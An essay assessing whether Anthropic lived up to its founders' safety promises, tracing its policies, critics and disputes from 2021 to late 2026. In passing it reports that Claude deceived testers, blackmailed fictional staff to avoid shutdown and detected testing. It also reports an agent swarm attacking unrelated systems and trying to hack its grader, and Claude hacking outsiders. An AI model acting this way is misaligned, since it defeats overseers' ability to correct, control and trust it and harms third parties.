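# Does Anthropic live up to its founders' ideals? The essays of November 2026

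## What Anthropic's founders promised, 2021 to early 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for Claude, a family of AI models that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, became chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish were among the other founders. They said their company would put safety first. In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, writers published several essays on whether it had. The answer depends on what the founders promised, which people who dealt with them in the early years remember differently.

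The founders had already done much to speed up AI. At OpenAI, several of them worked out the "scaling laws", which show that a language model improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. The same team led the training of GPT-3, the 2020 model that set off the industry's interest in very large language models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book on OpenAI that the Amodeis fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, over how he handled Microsoft's investment and the release of GPT-3. They also felt they had to move quickly, because the scaling laws implied that a competitor would cost more to build each year. Hao describes the split as being about power as well as safety. An Anthropic researcher who joined in 2021 has since called her an unreliable source on the company.

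Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its certificate of incorporation gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, with up to five trustees, has the power to choose a majority of the board. The trust is meant to let people who do not answer to investors decide who oversees the chief executive. Anthropic's early investors were unusual. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two technology billionaires who give heavily to AI safety work, joined the first funding round, and the crypto exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Amazon then invested $8 billion.

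### The founding case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest early statement of why such a company should exist. It begins by forecasting that the computing power used for the largest models, which had been growing about tenfold a year, would grow perhaps another thousandfold over the next five years. GPT-3 had used about 250 times more computing power than its predecessor, GPT-2. On that basis, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, and many of its staff thought it was much more likely than that.

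Nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. The company wrote that people overseeing a system more competent than themselves would be like a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. A competitive race could make the danger worse by pushing companies or governments to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

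Anthropic justifies building the technology by arguing that safety research has to be experimental and done at the frontier, meaning on the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Some dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any technique changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because the research involves retraining models and looking inside them.

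Anthropic conceded that this led to "a difficult trade-off". It had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety, but also avoid falling so far behind that its research no longer mattered. The essay contains no estimate of how much Anthropic's own presence would accelerate the field, or how much acceleration would be too much.

That gap matters less if powerful AI is coming regardless. In 2023 the company mostly assumed it was, and said it would have preferred a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. Amodei (2026) wrote more bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, others "will do so nearly as fast". If he is right, AI would advance at nearly the same pace without Anthropic, but the company could have a large effect on how carefully the work gets done.

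*Core views* also described three possible worlds and what the company would do in the worst of them. In the optimistic world, existing techniques are largely enough to make AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a big scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, a system broadly smarter than people cannot be controlled and should not be built. Anthropic's job in that world would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments could stop the development of dangerous systems. In a sentence critics have quoted against it ever since, the company added that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic world until it had good evidence otherwise.

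### The race to the top

One reason to be at the frontier is access to frontier models for research. Amodei also argues that a company that competes at the frontier while behaving well pushes its rivals to adopt the same practices, which he calls the race to the top. He told Time magazine that Anthropic was not claiming to be the good guys, and that it aimed to shift the whole industry so that any company in it could be a good guy.

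The two reasons require different amounts of racing. A laboratory could study a frontier model for years without selling it to anyone. But rivals have little reason to copy a company if it has no customers and they lose no one to it, so the race to the top works only if Anthropic sells good products and wins at least some of the time. Much of the later dispute comes from people who signed up for the first reason and then saw Anthropic act on the second.

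The main instrument of the race to the top was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. An RSP is a company's own policy on what safeguards and assessments more capable models require. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Once tests showed that a model had reached a level of dangerous capability, the company had to have the matching protections in place before going further. The first version also committed Anthropic to arrange its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below. Amodei hoped competitors would make similar commitments and governments would eventually make them law.

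Competitors did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind released comparable policies, which is the best early evidence that the mechanism works, though it shows only that rivals will copy a document. Paul Christiano, a researcher who was then a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, gave the policies a qualified welcome. He thought good ones could reduce risk dramatically and make regulation likelier. He also wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, and that an enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. (Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in 2026.)

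The founders' other piece of evidence is that they delayed releasing Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research. Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had been unsure how safe such a new technology was.

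Defenders can cite this as a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not give up so much. The sacrifice looks enormous now because OpenAI took the consumer market that winter. It is less clear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up in mid-2022, when few people expected a chatbot to become a mass product. Still, Anthropic did more than state its intentions, since it held back a working model.

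### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The delay fitted a common belief among Anthropic's early supporters that the company had promised never to release a model better than anyone else's. Anthropic promised less in print. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating what its models could do. These statements do not commit the company to staying behind its competitors, though a reader could easily take them that way, especially next to the remark about waiting for the gap to narrow.

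Other accounts concern what Amodei said in private. According to people who saw a post that has since disappeared, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported in 2025 that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had formed the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke with Amodei at length in late October 2022, came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, give the public access only to second-best ones, and let others release better models first before catching up.

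For a while the company's behaviour matched its founders' promises. Claude 2, released in 2023, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in April 2023, a month after *Core views* was published, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its peers on most common benchmarks. Later Claude models have also repeatedly advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

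When a critic raised this with some Anthropic employees, they said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the de facto priority a couple of years earlier. In March 2024, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that stress-tests the company's alignment work, described the change as a new strategy replacing an old one. The old strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for safety research. The new one was to write RSP commitments strong enough to keep Anthropic from contributing to catastrophe, then scale and deploy within them.

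Nobody has published a text in which Amodei makes the promise, and Gwern's account of it would still let the company build whatever it likes in private. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a promise. But several well-informed people who dealt with the company, two of them linked to large investments in it, came to believe much the same thing about its plans, and Anthropic does not seem to have told them when that belief stopped being true. Even an outside researcher who thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier said that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own conduct. That judgment seems about right, and it is serious because those leaders were asking for trust.

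### Two critiques from 2025

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp, published a long case against the founders. He called them "moderate accelerationists" and said he was writing a countercase, not a balanced analysis. He mainly criticised their work before Anthropic existed, arguing that Amodei's circle scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published their methods, which showed every competitor how to follow.

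Ellen denied that someone else would have done the same soon enough. Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but did not scale it as urgently until ChatGPT frightened its executives. Hao's reporting suggests that no Chinese team could have raised the money before ChatGPT. Ellen guessed that a ChatGPT-like product came at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and that OpenAI might not have managed it without Amodei's team.

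He also disputed the claim that scaling early was safer. That claim rests on a worry about "hardware overhang", which is that if AI progress waits while chips keep improving, whoever finally scales up can do so in one abrupt and dangerous leap. Ellen replied that buying more chips makes the industry produce more, so racing enlarges the supply it was meant to use up. But Christiano, looking back, judged the overhang effect real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

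Ellen's criticism of Anthropic itself was milder than his headline. He listed firsts such as a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once and another that could operate a computer, but he granted that none was a major advance and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI. He objected more strongly to Anthropic's work with the US military and the data company Palantir.

Tallinn himself replied that the founders would have found it no harder to raise money without him and might have got a better valuation, and that venture capital would have funded Anthropic from the start. He acknowledged that investing had signalled approval, which had given him pause at the time. Another reader argued that if everyone worried about AI stays away from the frontier, the first result is that people who do not worry will staff it, and any slowdown is a smaller, secondary benefit. The Anthropic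 researcher who distrusts Hao said that many of Ellen's facts were wrong and that he would have quit years ago had he believed the essay, but he did not go through them one by one. None of these replies really addresses Ellen's strongest point, which concerns GPT-3. Tallinn's reply shows that refusing to fund Anthropic would have changed little, but it leaves open whether the founders changed a lot by what they did at OpenAI. On that question Ellen has some historical evidence, though his number of years is a guess.

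Samin's essay, two months later, was about conduct and governance. Anyone can check parts of it against documents. Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to plan for a pause from later versions of the RSP without announcing the change. It also dropped the commitment to define each level's tests in advance, and acknowledged this only in a later changelog. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model to need the third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed what that level required against theft by its own employees.

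Anthropic had also asked at least some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and not to reveal that they had signed. It dropped the practice in July 2024, after an outsider, Oliver Habryka, made it public. McCandlish, the co-founder, then wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, said his had been quite explicit that he could not.

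Other parts rest on sources Samin does not name, especially his account of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and follow them. Samin says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and then to weaken it. The public record shows that the company opposed letting the state penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, arguing that so young a field did not yet have best practices. By Samin's count, Anthropic got five of the nine amendments it requested in full and three in part, but it never formally endorsed the bill, which the governor vetoed. The Anthropic researcher called the charge of weakening the bill "complicated" and the rest false, saying the company had been trying to weaken a strong bill that could not otherwise pass.

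Samin suspected that the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors might lack the power to dismiss the chief executive, depending on an unpublished agreement with investors. In a separate exchange, the same Anthropic researcher said he would resign if the trust were abolished without a good replacement. His questioner agreed that the trustees formally controlled board seats but doubted that they used this control independently of management.

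Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, thought the whole essay was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it. He asked whether "untrustworthy" meant compared with other AI companies, companies in general, or people, and argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds. Samin had anticipated this last point. He wrote that if the leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind should go in all directions, but they kept going toward fewer constraints. That is a decent test, although a company under growing commercial pressure could fail it without anyone lying.

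A commenter on Samin's essay was probably right that the real division is over how likely AI catastrophe is. People who think it unlikely can see Anthropic as a company with the usual compromises and better safety research than most, while those who think it likely find the same compromises intolerable because, in their view, the company is helping to cause what it warns about.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

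In January 2026, Amodei set out his own position in an essay of about 20,000 words, which critics have since used as their yardstick. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before.

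Its subject is "powerful AI", by which Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one to two years away, partly because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so helps to build its own successors. Recursive self-improvement is the full form of that loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster still. It is one route to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

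Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should fear if such a country suddenly appeared. First, it might have aims of its own. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks it treats a tidy theory as proof, and he dislikes what he calls "doomerism". But he reports that in laboratory tests Claude has deceived people and blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. He also reports that one version could tell when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. He concludes that the risk is real and measurable.

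He worries next about people using AI to kill on a large scale, chiefly with biological weapons. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple a would-be attacker's chance of success in some areas of the work. The company runs filters to block such use, which in some models account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He also worries about AI being used to seize power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat and, with some awkwardness, includes AI companies on the list. He repeats his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and fears that fortunes will grow so large that democracy stops working. Last, he worries about the unforeseen effects of a century's progress arriving in a decade.

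Despite these dangers, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI development "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if a single company stops, its rivals will carry on, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if every company in the democracies stops, the autocracies will carry on. He cannot see how anyone would persuade the autocracies to stop, given the money and military power at stake and the lack of any means of enforcement.

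The first of these repeats the founding case. The third matters most, but he spends the least time on it. Elsewhere in the essay he makes one exception to his scepticism about international agreements. He says countries might cooperate against biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want a massive bioterrorist attack. A dictatorship would not want an AI that escapes everyone's control either, and he does not explain why the same interest could not support an agreement to prevent that.

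He proposed instead a modest slowdown, made possible by the democracies' lead over the autocracies. He wanted the United States and its allies to refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would hold the autocracies back by a few years, and the democracies could "spend" that time building AI more carefully while still staying ahead. Within the democracies, common rules would restrain the race between companies. He wanted those rules to begin with transparency, as in recent laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, and to grow stricter only as evidence of danger accumulated. To address the economic damage, he suggested progressive taxation and private giving, and noted that Anthropic's founders had pledged 80% of their wealth.

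Amodei soon stopped calling for light rules. By June he was writing that he and like-minded people had been in a bind, because they could see where AI was heading but legislation can take years, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now wanted the US government to require testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

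## Policy changes, a resignation and the October 2026 exchange

In February 2026, a few months before Amodei asked Washington to make testing compulsory, Anthropic loosened the rules it had set for itself. Over the next eight months, a researcher resigned in protest, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and a leaked bill turned some of the company's natural allies against it. By the end of October, Amodei was defending Anthropic's record point by point on X.

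### What version 3 of the RSP changed

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its protections were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by the AI policy research group GovAI. A revision in October 2024 relaxed many details, but the company said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

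Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. The policy now sets out two lists of safeguards. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

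The gap between the lists is widest for the most advanced systems. One threshold covers models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. For these, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not steal and misuse the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that it has no dangerous goals of its own. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour and published reports, but says it cannot alone "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

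Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has built or is about to build such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic to stopping in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation people worry about most.

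Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published the same day. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and they hadn't. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ended there were newer models. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards were also probably more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited the RAND research institute's judgement that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

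The main argument in the policy itself is about collective action. If one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. This is the same argument that was made for founding Anthropic, and it could have been made in 2023 as easily as in 2026. Anthropic's account of what changed is that it had hoped governments would be helping by the time the promise became hard to keep, and they were not. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to stop anything.

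Anthropic did take on new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it publicly grades itself against. These duties make the company easier to criticise but don't oblige it to stop. It revised the policy four more times by July.

The company was blunter with the press. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. That question is awkward for the race to the top because the original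 RSP was the best example of a practice that rivals had copied, and they can copy a retreat just as easily.

The clause about being in the lead will be hard to use. Companies keep their strongest models private for months, so clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare. A company that hopes to use the clause also has to get well ahead first, which means racing.

### Coxon's resignation

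Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text. On 8 September, aged 27, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt.

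He argued that both companies' safety work was real but too weak to withstand the pressure on it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

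The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

The 10% is one researcher's judgment, and nobody has a method for measuring it. The remark about the plan is better evidence, because Hubinger leads the alignment work he was describing and had reason to make it sound better. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it should act as though alignment might be impossible until it had good evidence otherwise. By Hubinger's account, it still lacked that evidence for superintelligence three and a half years later.

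Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had offered no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no law. The complaint is partly fair, because the post is weak evidence of any particular misconduct. But Coxon's central claim was about incentives, and Hubinger had just confirmed the part that most needed an insider to confirm it.

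Anthropic said little at first and did not immediately answer the Associated Press. The AP's report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), recalled an earlier company statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei later answered a question about Coxon on television, and Nate Soares's November essay refers to that answer. Amodei's longer response to the public alarm came four days after the resignation.

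### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January Amodei had called the idea of stopping AI development untenable. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, could also outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems, and he thought the industry should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

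The other was an incident that summer involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents, and that every company should act as if this one had happened to it.

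He uses "pacing the frontier" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have. He says explicitly that training and technical progress would continue. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too simple to learn from, and he compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative. He thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities, and they used that time well.

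The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuous, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company keeps its commitments and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors would find it legally difficult to do some of this together, so governments would have to help. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

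Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of the others. The second step depends on its competitors, and the third on states. Amodei wanted to gain the time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. So in September Anthropic volunteered for closer scrutiny, while any slowing had to wait for others to act. This fits the reasoning behind version 3 of the RSP, and inspection has to come early because no one can verify compliance with a pacing agreement without it. But the title would have misled a reader who took it as a description of what Anthropic was about to do.

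The third step is still a real change from January, when Amodei had all but ruled out such an agreement. Now he wanted governments to try. (Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with further proposals.)

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes and that regulation could change it, but objected to who was proposing the rules. Anthropic was by then winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Amodei was also asking for government involvement, so the two disagreed less than Karpf's title suggests. A month later, the public learned what kind of government involvement Anthropic had privately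 requested.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

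Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could then block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

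Commerce could not block the model itself but would have to persuade a federal court to do so. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing in the draft told the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

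The draft bill would also override, or preempt, three state laws that regulate frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model even harder to get.

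Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would also override some state laws and require outside evaluators, but it would set standards for them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. But he credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

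Mowshowitz had first written about the draft the day after the leak. He said Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. He was not sure the bill was better than no bill, given how much state law it would remove.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave the fullest defence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered him passage by passage. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's published ideas would look like as law. He said the draft translated those ideas for a few offices and left out some things the company wanted, including the September ideas on pacing, which were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who circulates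 a bill is asking for what is in it, and that offering this one as a starting point as late as September was a bad sign.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state law only with a very strong federal standard. He compared this to nuclear safety, where federal law already takes precedence, and noted that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that put no limits on state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the wording to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its own model. Mowshowitz accepted that revising the text was better than standing by it, but said the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

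They disagreed most sharply about blocking models. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but he also wanted to guard against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz said those were the wrong comparisons, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace safety the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. On this point, Cimino's own analogy weakens the case for his bill. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He said it had already done roughly that with Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

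That episode explains some of the drafting. A company that has had a model taken down without a proper process has good reason to want judges involved, and Hashim too read the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration. But besides a fair process, the draft included a high burden of proof, which is a separate matter.

Cimino defended the damage thresholds by saying Anthropic had copied them from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to revisit them. Mowshowitz thought the old thresholds had been a compromise from a time when nobody could point to a real example, and the Hugging Face incident had since provided one. Amodei himself said the incident did minimal economic damage, but he had also used it to argue that the entire industry should slow down. Under the draft, Commerce would have needed to convince a judge that the same agents were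 about to do a billion dollars of damage.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

### Calvin's nine charges and Amodei's answer

Calvin was not satisfied. On 19 October he wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, boiled down to asking what Anthropic even is. Calvin listed nine things the company had done in the past year:

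1. It set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. It reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It put massive amounts of its own computing power into speeding up AI research.
5. In version 3 of the RSP, it abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable.
6. It was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding in it about models used only inside the company.
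7. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the model had bad goals. It later walked this back.
8. It responded to the White House's SI Accords by commenting that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It gave Congress the draft bill.

Amodei replied on 21 October in a long post on X. He wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day, but he rejected Calvin's overall argument. He said that much of what Calvin objected to followed from the race to the top, and that repeated experience had taught him the strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. He also argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety over the same year far outweighed Calvin's examples.

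He gave nine of his own. Anthropic had backed SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and politically dangerous to support, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its protections against biological misuse were so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *I take responsibility*. In February it had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until better safeguards were ready in June. Amodei wrote that the delay had probably cost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead that had been several months long.

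He also cited *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay in which Amodei had called for tougher laws, and the company's clash with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. He noted that Anthropic supported controls on chip exports, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control and published long reports on its models' risks. It had also recently given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

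Amodei then answered Calvin's charges in three groups. He said the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude and computing power to speed up research (charges 1 to 4) were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. He defended the new RSP and the compliance framework (5 and 6), saying the company needed flexibility. He said the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill (7 to 9) could have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei qualified this admission, seeming to think that a company making many decisions should expect some errors and that this number was not obviously too high.

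The answer to the first four is the least satisfying. A deal for computing power adds to a company's capacity for years after the company signs it, so signing before September doesn't settle whether Anthropic still means to use all of that capacity as fast as it can. Calling the purchases ordinary business also concedes part of Calvin's point, since the founders had said Anthropic would not be an ordinary business.

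### Which of these acts were costly signals?

Amodei's defence relies on his nine decisions being costly signals, but cost alone doesn't prove sincerity. Suppose an act that earns trust costs a company C, and being trusted is worth B to it in customers, recruits and friendly regulators. A cynical company will act only if B is greater than C. A sincere company also values the safety it gains, at V, so it will act whenever B + V is greater than C. The act therefore distinguishes the two only when C is between B and B + V. If C is less than B, or if outside pressure forces the act, both companies do it and observers learn nothing about the sincerity of either.

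For Anthropic, B is unusually large because safety is its brand and in October it was about to sell shares. Its sacrifices therefore have to be bigger than another company's to prove much. Outsiders can't measure any of these quantities, but they can compare Anthropic with its rivals, whose commercial incentives are broadly similar. A sacrifice that rivals decline to make is harder to attribute to self-interest.

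The biological safeguards do well on this test. They cost money on every query and annoy legitimate customers, and if rivals can use them to win customers from Anthropic, those rivals have presumably chosen to be less strict. Support for export controls does fairly well too, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was abandoning the same position, although the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic sacrificed comparatively little for the essay and the reports. SB 53 is somewhere in between, because backing it hurt Anthropic politically, but the law requires companies to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic had done since 2023.

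The four-month delay of Mythos looks like the largest sacrifice. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws by October, so the delay took up a large part of the time Anthropic had without a close competitor. But a company that cared only about profit might also have hesitated to sell a powerful hacking tool before it had safeguards, because the first large attack would have damaged its business and its relations with Washington.

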